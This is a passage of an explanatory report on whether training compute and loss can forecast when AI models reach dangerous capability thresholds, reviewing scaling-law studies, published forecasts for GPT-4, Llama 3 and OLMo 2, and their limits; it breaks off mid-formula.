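# Predicting dangerous AI capabilities from training compute and loss

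## What is being predicted, and from what

A large language model predicts text by assigning a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next in a passage. Training uses a great deal of computation to adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. Since 2020 researchers have known that the predictions improve in a regular way as computation grows, and developers rely on this to plan training runs that they can usually afford to do only once. Safety researchers and regulators would like to use the same regularity to predict the point at which a model could carry out a network attack, help someone make a biological weapon or change people's political views.

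It isn't obvious that the regularity can supply this. What improves so predictably is the guessing of the next token, and a good deal has to hold before anyone can get from there to a claim about harm. The inference has four links:

1. Compute to loss: more training computation gives a model with lower loss, that is, one that predicts text better.
2. Loss to task score: a model that predicts text better gets more right on some particular test.
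3. Task score to dangerous capability: a model with a high score on the test can do the dangerous thing outside the test.
4. Capability to harm: somebody uses the ability, or the model acts on it unbidden, and serious damage follows.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper on using compute in regulation, gives a shorter chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Heim and Koessler grant that none of these correlations is perfect and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, but they defend it as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look.

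Each link needs its own evidence. Even if several hundred training runs fit a curve of loss against compute, they don't show whether a high score on a virology quiz goes with skill in the laboratory. This is also the reason to separate task scores from capabilities, which the shorter chain treats as one. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) lists several reasons a score may not reflect a capability: test questions leak into the training data, answer keys contain mistakes, and changing the names in an arithmetic problem can shift a model's results. For dangerous skills, a further problem is that results from different tests do not combine into one profile of a model. *FUSE* (2026), a proposal for a common testing framework, found this in its survey of existing tests, which range from questions about hazardous knowledge to long tasks that a model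 must carry out by itself.

Whether a dangerous capability leads to harm depends largely on factors that can't be measured from the model itself. Heim and Koessler list how many people want to misuse such systems and how competent they are, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with an attack.

### Counting the computation

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). It is easy to confuse with chip speed, which is measured in FLOP per second.

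A simple estimate of training compute uses only the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. When a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass takes about 2N FLOP. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice that. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) adds these to get 6N FLOP per training token, or 6ND for the whole run.

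Take Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta gives the same figure. It measured about 400 trillion operations per second on each of 16,384 chips, and at that rate the run would take about 67 days. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) puts the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B used about 120 times as much, a little over two orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

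The 6ND shortcut is accurate enough for most purposes. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports more detailed operation counts for six models, ranging from 1 per cent below the 6ND figure to 10 per cent above it. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, N counts only the active parameters, as in *UberWeb* (2026). Errors are larger when a developer keeps N or D secret and outsiders have to guess.

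### From compute to loss

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, averaged over a test text. The loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14 per cent. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss, or sometimes a task score, to compute, model size or data.

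Kaplan and colleagues fitted the first well-known scaling laws for language models, using networks from under a thousand to 1.5 billion parameters. Loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute, while the shape of the network hardly mattered. The exponent for compute was about 0.05, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. They recommended using extra compute mostly to train bigger models, with ten times the compute calling for a model 5.5 times as large but only 1.8 times as much data.

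Developers followed this advice, but it turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They attributed the conflict to the earlier team lowering the learning rate (the size of the adjustments during training) on the same timetable in every run. A model measured partway through a run therefore looked worse than one whose run was planned to stop at that point, which made training on less data look less effective than it is. To test their rule, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same compute budget as Gopher, an older model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

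The formula they fitted has become the standard one:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor. No increase in model size or data can remove it, because text is partly unpredictable (nobody can know how a stranger will finish "my favourite colour is"). A/N^α is the loss added by having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on only D tokens. E, A, B, α and β are all estimated by the fit.

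The first published values were somewhat off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read 240 of the data points off a figure and fitted them again. They traced the discrepancy to a fitting routine that had stopped too early and to rounding in the published numbers. Their version is

L(N, D) = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

with E at 1.82 where Hoffmann and colleagues had 1.69. Put Chinchilla's size and data into it and the loss comes to 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97. Gopher gets 1.817 + 0.050 + 0.132, or 2.00: the larger network lowers one penalty and the smaller dataset more than makes up for it. The gap is under 0.03. Yet on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Chinchilla averaged 67.5 per cent, more than seven points above Gopher. The two models differed in a few other details of training, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean. Still, it gives a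 sense of the scale on which loss has to be right if one wants to read task scores off it.

In the refitted model, if a developer always splits the compute budget optimally, the part of the loss above E is proportional to compute to the power −0.18, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of it. The size of that part is uncertain. Chinchilla's loss is about 0.16 above E on the new fit and about 0.23 above it on the original, even though both fits describe largely the same training runs.

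Compute alone doesn't determine the loss either, because the split between N and D also matters. The Chinchilla work found that around 20 tokens per parameter was best, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for training loss at a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use will prefer to train a small model for much longer, because it is cheaper to run. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 1,875 tokens per parameter and, by the 6ND estimate, took more compute than Chinchilla, a model nearly nine times its size. Comparing raw loss between developers is also risky because the constants in these formulas depend on the text and on how the developer cuts it into tokens.

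Scaling laws describe well-tuned training. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. They saw no law when they tried 4 or 16 training settings at each model size, but got an accurate one when they tried 256. Larger models were much less sensitive to the choice of settings, so poor tuning is less of a concern for large runs than for the small runs used to forecast them.

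### Later training, and computation at use

Everything so far concerns pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Post-training is all the training after that, which teaches the model to follow instructions, brings its answers closer to what people prefer and strengthens particular skills such as coding. According to Heim and Koessler, fine-tuning usually uses around 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, though it used about 14 per cent in one case at language-model scale. They say the gains from post-training improvements could equal those from 5 to 20 times more training compute. These figures predate the spread of reasoning models.

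A reasoning model is trained to work through long chains of thought before it answers, using reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful outputs. This training adds compute after pretraining, and the long chains of thought increase inference compute, the computation used when somebody runs a trained model. A user can also increase inference compute without changing the model's parameters, by letting it think for longer or make many attempts.

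Because training and inference compute can partly substitute for each other, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of their logarithms as a better, though still imperfect, guide to capability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) focuses on pretraining for practical reasons but calls pretraining compute a "highly imperfect proxy for risk". The best-supported scaling laws therefore describe pretraining, which comes before much of what makes a model useful or dangerous.

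### What a threshold looks like

The chain ends at the capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and also during development if a model reaches Critical, whether or not it plans a release.

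The biological threshold for High is roughly that the model gives a novice with only basic technical training meaningful help towards making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. The cyber threshold is that the model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well defended targets. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the underlying worry partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors".

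Neither threshold is a number, so someone has to decide which test results count as crossing it, and that decision may be inconclusive. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a new model. A forecast of when a model will cross a threshold is therefore partly a forecast of someone's judgement, which makes it harder to score than a forecast of loss.

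### Why forecast what one can test

Once a model exists, its developer can test it directly, which is better than extrapolating. But if safeguards have to be in place during development, test results after training come too late, because there are already finished parameters to steal. OpenAI reported in that August announcement that it had reached its conclusion "last night". A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, however, and Heim and Koessler point out that this leaves time to tighten security for the run itself.

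A developer without a forecast can assume the worst. OpenAI did something close to this in December 2025, when it began planning as though each new model could reach its High threshold for cybersecurity, as Axios reported in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). This approach is sensible when the threshold is near but burdensome when it is far off, and it doesn't help the developer tell which is the case.

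Forecasters can predict the score a model will reach with a given amount of training compute, for example that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP will solve 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. They can also predict how much compute a model will need to reach a given score. A legislator would want this second forecast before setting a compute threshold, an amount of training compute that triggers a duty or a test. Both forecasts come from the same curve, but a small error in the score can correspond to a large error in the compute. If a score rises by ten points for every tenfold increase in compute, a forecast that is off by five points misjudges the compute needed by a factor of about three. Some scores do not rise steadily but seem to jump from near chance, a pattern researchers call emergence.

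The date of crossing also depends on budgets, chip supply and better methods that reach the same result with less compute. Effective compute adjusts for these methods. OpenAI's models went from 27 per cent on a capture-the-flag exercise, a set of hacking puzzles, in August 2025 to 76 per cent that November. Those scores have dates but no FLOP counts, so they can show a trend over time but not how scores change with compute. The studies in the following sections mostly concern scores at a given amount of compute and the amount of compute at which a threshold is crossed. Converting that amount into a date also requires a growth rate for compute. At the fourfold yearly growth that Heim and Koessler reported in 2024, the factor of three in the example above corresponds to about ten months.

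## Forecasting task scores from smaller training runs

Before a developer commits months of chip time to one large model, it can train a few dozen small ones with the same architecture, data and training method, varying only their size and length of training. It can then fit a curve to their results and extend it to the large model. This design isolates the first two links of the chain (compute to loss, and loss to task score) better than any other, because only scale should vary. Once the large model is trained, the developer can compare its score with the forecast.

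The value of an accurate forecast as evidence depends partly on when it was made. A developer can record a forecast before the large run finishes. More often, researchers already have the large model and leave it out when fitting the curve, which is called a hold-out test. This is weaker evidence because they can try several formulas and ways of cleaning the data and see which gives the best prediction.

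### Two steps from compute to score

Accuracy is awkward to extrapolate directly. On an exam with four options per question, the smallest models score about 25 per cent, and somewhat larger ones may do no better. Scores then climb and level off near the top. Loss changes much more smoothly, so many forecasters first predict the large model's loss from its size and data, and then predict its accuracy from that loss.

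*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes both steps in full. The first step uses the Chinchilla formula, but with L as a task loss instead of the loss on general text. The task loss measures how little probability the model assigns to the correct answers to the test's questions, per byte of answer. For example, one question in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, describes a woman outdoors with a bucket and a dog that wants to avoid a bath, then gives four possible continuations. The task loss is calculated only on the correct one, in which the dog gets wet and runs off again. The continuation with the lowest loss counts as the model's answer.

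The second step turns task loss into accuracy with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

Acc(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L0))) + b

Here b is roughly the score from random guessing, a is the distance from b to the maximum score, L0 is the loss at which the score is halfway between the two, and k sets the steepness. The fitted k is negative because accuracy falls as loss rises. Each test has its own sigmoid.

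A small error in the predicted loss can produce a large error in the predicted score. On a hypothetical test where accuracy = 1/(1 + exp(20(L − L0))), a model whose loss L equals L0 scores 50 per cent. If the forecaster's estimate of its loss is 0.02 too high, the predicted score is 1/(1 + e^0.4), or 40 per cent, which is ten points too low. For a model that scores 95 per cent, the same error in loss lowers the predicted score by only about two points. Forecasts are therefore most sensitive to errors in loss near the middle of the curve, where anyone predicting when a model will cross a threshold is likely to be looking.

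If L were ordinary text loss and the model were about Chinchilla's size, the same 0.02 error in L would also misplace the crossing point by about a factor of two in compute. Under the refitted formula, such a model's loss is about 0.16 above the floor, and reducing that gap to 0.14 takes about twice the compute.

For loss on general text, the first step is fairly robust. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that readers could interpret the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper in three ways, which differed by up to 15 per cent. They refitted the law under each interpretation, and the constants barely changed. The constants changed substantially only when they deliberately distorted the counts. For example, adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters across all the models moved the exponent for model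 size to values between 0.20 and 0.48. Task losses are harder to predict. Bhagia and colleagues' formula fitted their small models to within about 1 per cent, but it missed the task losses of their two large models by 5.2 and 6.6 per cent on average. On a task loss of 1, an error of 5 per cent is 0.05, more than twice the error in the example above.

### The forecasts for GPT-4, Llama 3 and OLMo 2

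OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known attempt. Shortly after the training run began, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a private collection of its own code, using models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. The formula was a power law with a floor, L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is training compute. The prediction was close, judging by OpenAI's chart, though the report does not quantify the error.

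OpenAI also predicted something nearer to a skill. HumanEval is a set of small programming problems in Python, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate:

−average of log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

OpenAI registered predictions of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of coding problems, before training ended. It excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The GPT-4 Technical Report charts only the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for four of the other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

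OpenAI restricted the forecast to problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in a large number of tries, because a pass rate near zero is very hard to estimate and its logarithm is harder still. The forecast therefore covers problems that much smaller models could already solve occasionally. It doesn't show whether OpenAI could have predicted success on a problem that none of those models had solved.

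One task in the same report, hindsight neglect, did not follow its earlier trend. In this task, the model must judge whether somebody was right to take a bet, given the odds. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, the model first sees worked examples in which good bets always won and bad bets always lost, then a case where the odds and the outcome conflict, such as a good bet that lost. The right answer depends only on the odds, but a model can easily learn from the examples to judge by the outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on this task, but GPT-4 did better. Extending the downward trend would have predicted the opposite, and if the task had been a dangerous one, the forecast would have been falsely reassuring. OpenAI presented the result as a sign that some capabilities remain hard to predict, and said it planned to register forecasts for various capabilities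 before future large runs.

Meta's forecast for Llama 3 extrapolated about as far. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports small runs of between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, and the flagship used about 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of them. To forecast the flagship's score on ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, Meta first related compute to the loss on the correct answers, then related that loss to accuracy with a sigmoid. It also fitted the sigmoid to Llama 2 models, which were older but had used more compute than the small runs, so the accuracy curve included data much closer to the flagship. The paper says the forecast "only slightly underestimates" the final score, but it gives no error figure and shows a forecast result only for ARC Challenge.

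Bhagia and colleagues published much more detail. Their "ladder" consists of 16 models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on one, two, five and ten times the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens. The targets were two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. Training the whole ladder took about 1 per cent as much compute as training the two targets. By the 6ND rule, the ladder's largest run used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, and the targets used about 80 and 200 times as much.

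On four of the eight tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag, the ladder predicted both targets to within two points. The average error across all eight was about four points. The worst predictions were for ARC Challenge, the test on which Meta had done so well, and were about 17 per cent away from the actual scores. The first step had overestimated the task loss. When Bhagia and colleagues replaced the task loss with loss on ordinary web text, the ARC Challenge error for the smaller target fell from 16.9 per cent to 1.4 per cent. But the same change raised the MMLU error for the larger target from 0.7 per cent to 5.0 per cent. The ladder offers only a partial guide to which loss will suit which test. Tests whose task loss varied more between the last few snapshots of a small model tended to have larger forecast errors (a correlation of 0.82).

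The method's forecast for ARC Challenge was inaccurate, even though it extrapolated over a much shorter distance than Meta did. This makes the Llama 3 result weaker evidence that the technique is reliable. Meta chose to publish that result, and it is a single success on one test.

### How many tasks follow a curve

In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) tested forecasts across many tasks that were not chosen for being predictable. They trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of text. They predicted the loss of two larger runs from experiments that took 300 times less compute, and the error rate averaged over many tasks from experiments that took 20 times less. Their claim about tasks applies only to this average.

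Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to those results and looked at the 46 tasks one at a time. They called a task predictable if its score followed the loss closely along a straight line, after a standard transformation of the loss. Eighteen tasks qualified, or 39 per cent. They sorted the other 28 into five kinds:

- inverse: scores get worse as the loss improves
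- nonmonotonic: scores change direction along the way
- noisy: there is a trend, but the scores scatter widely around it
- trendless: scores don't respond to the loss
- breakthrough: scores stay flat and then climb steeply

The 39 per cent figure comes from a single set of models and depends on the straight-line form, so it is not a success rate for forecasting in general. It counts breakthrough tasks as failures even though a sigmoid can describe their shape, though fitting the sigmoid before the climb starts is harder. The figure does show that a smooth average can hide a majority of irregular tasks. This matters for safety because a good forecast of the average is of little use to a developer who is worried about one particular ability.

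Comparing models trained on different text requires measuring their loss on a common text, and Lourie, Hu and Cho found that the choice of that text can change the comparison. On HellaSwag, models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, fell on the same curve of score against loss when they measured loss on C4. When they measured it on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared to do much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a question-answering test, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which collection looked better.

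Lourie, Hu and Cho then compared ten tasks that also appear in a second project, which had trained its own models on some of the same text. CommonsenseQA changed direction with scale in the first project but followed a clean scaling law in the second. The projects had set up the test differently, with fewer answer options per question in the first. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the first project but not in the second, where the models covered too narrow a range of losses for a trend to appear. A scaling law that one team finds for a test may therefore not hold for another team's version of it. Lourie, Hu and Cho add that their conclusion applies to current practice, and that better techniques might overcome some of these problems.

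The multiple-choice format makes task scores harder to forecast. According to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), this is because the scores also depend on the probability that models place on the wrong options. Suppose more training raises a model's probability for the right answer from 0.2 to 0.3, but raises its probability for one wrong answer from 0.1 to 0.35. Its task loss improves, but its answer changes from right to wrong. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options too. There is a broader dispute about how much the choice of metric accounts for sudden jumps in scores.

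### Attempts to do better

Researchers may not have tuned their small models well enough, which could make a real law look like noise. The 2026 experiments on tiny models needed 256 training settings per size to reveal an accurate law. With 64 settings, the law was visible but extrapolated poorly. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9 per cent of settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million.

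Those experiments measured pretraining loss and did not include rerunning the 46 tasks with better tuning, so they are of limited help in forecasting task scores. Lourie and colleagues assume that models with equal loss have equal ability if they were trained on the same data, and they say that this assumption fails when the data change. They also found that tuning doesn't make long extrapolations reliable. When they repeatedly fitted the law to fresh samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes, the curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, because the estimated floor varied widely between samples. Extrapolation worked over about one order of magnitude. Beyond that, they recommend using the fits for a qualitative picture of how a design scales.

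Another reply is to drop the middle step. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study from Apple, fitted accuracy directly to compute:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. The researchers ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict the results of larger runs. The direct law had a mean relative error of 2.0 per cent, compared with 6.4 and 6.7 per cent for two versions of the two-step method. They attribute the two-step method's larger errors to errors in the first step carrying over into the second. In a fuller table covering twelve tests, the direct law's average error was 4.7 per cent. Its largest relative errors were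 in mathematics and code, at 9.7 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 13.4 per cent on LBPP, a programming test.

Bhagia and colleagues had found the reverse. Their predictions of accuracy directly from model size and data were off by more than 30 points on average. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because Krajewski and colleagues used a different formula, kept the ratio of tokens to parameters at 20, and excluded runs that scored less than five points above chance. Most importantly, they predicted scores only for models with at most 6.7 times the compute of those in the fit. Many smooth curves would predict well over so short a range, and a more flexible formula they also tried did nearly as well.

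None of the 46 tasks asked a model to write out a solution. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, took up this gap with 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. Their score is pass-at-k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They worked with Pythia, a public family of eight models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and fitted

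−log(pass-at-k) = E0 + C0/C^α

with separate constants for each k. Then they pretended not to know the result for the most expensive model, which had used about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and predicted it from cheaper ones. On GSM8K the forecast became reliable only once the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target, or one and a half when k was 10,000. For k of 1 or 100, the remaining error was then about 10 per cent of the logarithm. If the true pass rate is 10 per cent, that means a forecast between roughly 8 and 13 per cent, which is good enough for many purposes.

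The fitted constants are less reliable than the forecast. For the smallest k on GSM8K, the fitted floor E0 is about 2. Taken literally, that means the pass rate could never exceed e^(−2), or 14 per cent, however much compute was used. Yet OpenAI reported 92 per cent for GPT-4 on the same test (with some of its practice problems in the training data). Models trained with the Pythia recipe might really have stalled, but it is more likely that the ceiling could not be estimated from such weak models. The floor disappears as k grows, which suggests that allowing many attempts gives a clearer signal from models that rarely succeed.

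Schaeffer and colleagues also tried predicting the pass rate from the probability that a model gives to a correct worked solution. The constants of this law hardly changed even when they fitted it to models trained with 100,000 times less compute than the target. But its forecasts were no more accurate overall, and the law covers only the second step. Forecasters must still use compute to predict the probability that a future model will give to those solutions.

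Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) developed a similar idea in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps in an expert's solution. They run such solutions through the model and measure, at each token, how uncertain it is and how high it ranks the expert's next token, giving extra weight to positions such as rare tokens. Using these measurements from early snapshots of a training run, they forecast accuracy at up to 18 times the compute, with roughly half the error of existing methods. On hard reasoning tests, small models and early snapshots all score about the same, so this may be the only kind of early signal available.

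Instead of fitting a formula, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) at New York University trained a small neural network to predict how task scores would develop. Their paper, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, used records of 144 public training runs, each with scores on 66 tasks. The network's mean error was 1.99 points, against 3.56 for logistic curves of the kind used in the two-step method, even though the researchers gave the curves an advantage by supplying the true future loss. The logistic curves' error was about four times as large on model families unlike those in the training records as on familiar ones. The network also gives a range with each forecast, and ranges meant to contain 80 per cent of the results contained 77.6 per cent.

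The network uses the first 20 per cent of a training run to predict the other 80 per cent, rather than using small models to predict a large one, so a developer could use it only after training had begun. Much of its accuracy also seems to come from extending the earlier scores. On MMLU, the full version had an error of 2.0 points, and a version given no information about loss had an error of 2.1. If a score were still at chance level after the first fifth of the run, there would be little to extend. Hu and colleagues' method could still be useful as an early warning for a developer who wants to pause a run before the model reaches some level of ability.

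The forecasts that did go from smaller models to a larger one differ greatly in how far they reached:

| Forecast | Target's compute relative to the largest run in the fit | Reported error |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4's loss on code | at least 10,000 times | shown in a chart only |
| OpenAI: part of HumanEval | at least 1,000 times | shown in a chart only |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*: ARC Challenge | about 3,800 times (loss step) | shown in a chart only |
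| Bhagia and colleagues: eight tests | about 80 and 200 times | about 4 points on average |
| Schaeffer and colleagues: GSM8K | up to about 100 times | about 10 per cent of the log pass rate (k of 1 or 100) |
| Krajewski and colleagues: twelve tests | up to 6.7 times | about 2 points on average |

The longest extrapolations come from developers who reported a few successes without error figures. Studies that published their errors extrapolated by at most about two orders of magnitude, and the smallest errors came from the shortest extrapolation.

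### Dangerous tasks and later training

None of these studies forecast a dangerous capability. They test school science, common sense, arithmetic and short programs, and HumanEval is probably the closest to a skill that an attacker would need. This partly reflects researchers' interests, but the method also needs small models that succeed some of the time. A model with 190 million parameters will fail every time it is asked to break into a network, and scores that are all zero fit almost any curve, so they give little basis for predicting how larger models will do.

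The successful forecasts mostly avoided this problem by leaving out the hard cases. OpenAI dropped problems that its small models couldn't solve, and the Apple team dropped runs that scored close to chance. Bhagia and colleagues expect questions that are too hard for small models to be one source of failure. These successes are therefore evidence about predicting abilities that small models already have in part, but the abilities that most worry safety researchers are largely ones that small models lack.

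Allowing thousands of attempts, or measuring the probability a model assigns to an expert's solution, might produce a signal earlier. Patel and colleagues suggest that specialists working with AI could write solutions for fields such as drug discovery and protein design, where current models aren't yet competent. In principle, somebody could do the same for the steps of a cyberattack, but it's unclear whether this would work. Predicting each line of a written attack from the lines before it is much easier than carrying out an attack on a network that responds, so a forecast based on written attacks might overstate a model's ability to carry one out.

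Forecasts also depend on the training data. Models that the Apple team trained only on C4 kept improving on general questions but stayed near chance on mathematics and code. A forecast of hacking skill would therefore hold only for the mix of text used in the small runs. A developer that later added a large body of security research, or filtered out virology papers, would have to fit the curve again.

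Finally, most of these forecasts are for models that have not finished training. The Apple and Pythia results describe models straight out of pretraining, and Bhagia and colleagues measured their targets even earlier, before a last stage of pretraining on selected data. In 2023 this may not have mattered much for exam questions, because OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after post-training. But that was before reasoning models, and even a short final stage can change scores enough to throw off a forecast. When Meta ended the pretraining of its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with practice problems from GSM8K and MATH, the model's scores on the two benchmarks rose by 24.0 and 6.4 per cent. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the same step had almost no effect on the 405-billion-parameter model. A correction for later training would thus have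 to vary with model size, since one based on the small models would have predicted a gain that the large model did not show.

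## Whether equal loss means equal ability

A forecast built on small training runs works only as long as the large model follows the same recipe. Some researchers have defended a stronger claim, that a model's loss determines what it can do, and that its size and training compute matter only because they affect the loss. If they are right, much of the recipe would stop mattering, and a small model trained for a long time would have the same abilities as a large one trained briefly whenever their losses were equal. A developer could then watch for a dangerous capability by tracking loss alone, and compute would just be a rough way to estimate loss.

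It isn't obvious why models with equal pretraining loss should have equal ability. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that the probability a model gives to a correct answer depends on its loss on that one answer, whereas pretraining loss is an average over every token in the training data, most of which have nothing to do with the question. Two models could therefore have the same average loss but give a particular answer different probabilities, and only experiments can show how often this happens.

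### Different sizes, same text

Du and colleagues trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The two smaller models trained on 3 trillion tokens and the largest on 2.5 trillion. The researchers saved a snapshot of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 tasks, from trivia and reading comprehension to exams and school arithmetic. For each task, the scores of all three models fell on the same curve when plotted against training loss, but on most tasks they followed different curves when plotted against compute.

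Snapshots are an imperfect substitute for finished models because the learning rate has not yet come down. Du and colleagues so also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens, each with a learning-rate schedule matched to its token count. Finished models with equal loss again had roughly equal scores. Two public families, Pythia and Meta's first LLaMA models, showed the same pattern, except that early in training the largest LLaMA scored lower than smaller ones at the same loss, possibly because Meta had smoothed the curves in its charts.

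On eight of the 12 tasks, scores rose steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four, all three models scored at chance until their loss had fallen to about 2.2, and only then began to improve. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and GSM8K in English and in Chinese. On the two exams, the turning point remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy, a result that bears on the dispute over whether such jumps are artefacts of scoring. They describe the pattern with a threshold η:

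score above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

With a fixed amount of training data, a scaling law of the Chinchilla type reduces to L(N) = L∞ + (N0/N)^α, where L∞ is the lowest loss that size alone can reach. Setting L equal to η gives the smallest model that reaches the threshold:

N = N0 × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

This would be very useful to a forecaster who knew the threshold η, but finding η requires a model that has already crossed it. All 28 smaller models stayed near chance on the four tasks, so someone who had trained only those models could not have located the threshold or even known that there was one. There is also little reason to expect a dangerous skill to appear at the same loss at which exam scores start to improve. The four tasks are two kinds of test, each in two languages, so their shared threshold of 2.2 is weaker evidence for a general pattern than it seems.

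The basic finding has held up in later work. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared runs of several sizes with different ways of expanding the training data. The results of all the runs fell on one curve when plotted against validation loss (loss on text held back from training). The accuracy curve, however, showed only the mean of five tests.

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares a much more varied set of 31 public models, whose developers used different data, tokenizers and architectures. The title refers to an old equivalence between prediction and compression. With the best possible code, storing a token to which the model gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A text that the model predicts well can therefore be stored in fewer bits, and the number of bits per character is the loss in other units.

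Huang and colleagues measured models' bits per character on recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, and compared it with their scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. For the general-purpose models, the correlation between average bits per character and average score was −0.93, where −1 would mean a perfect straight line. A model's average score differed from the fitted line by about 3 points, which is close to the variation that rewording the questions can produce.

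Some models did better than the line predicted. Three of Alibaba's Qwen models had unusually high mathematics scores, and a check for memorised text suggested that they had trained on practice problems from GSM8K and MATH and on some of MATH's test problems. Huang and colleagues left them out of the mathematics fit. DeepSeek's coding models also scored above the line on two programming tests. The researchers suspected specialised training data but could not confirm this. Because scores near chance are too noisy, the researchers studied only well-trained models that already had the abilities in question, so the line gives little indication of where a new ability will appear.

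### Same loss, different text

The condition that makes the claim hold emerged when Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, changed one ingredient of training at a time. They used over 6,000 snapshots, some from models they trained themselves and some from public ones. For each recipe, they related loss on general text to loss on the correct answers of tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag, using

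L_test = K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

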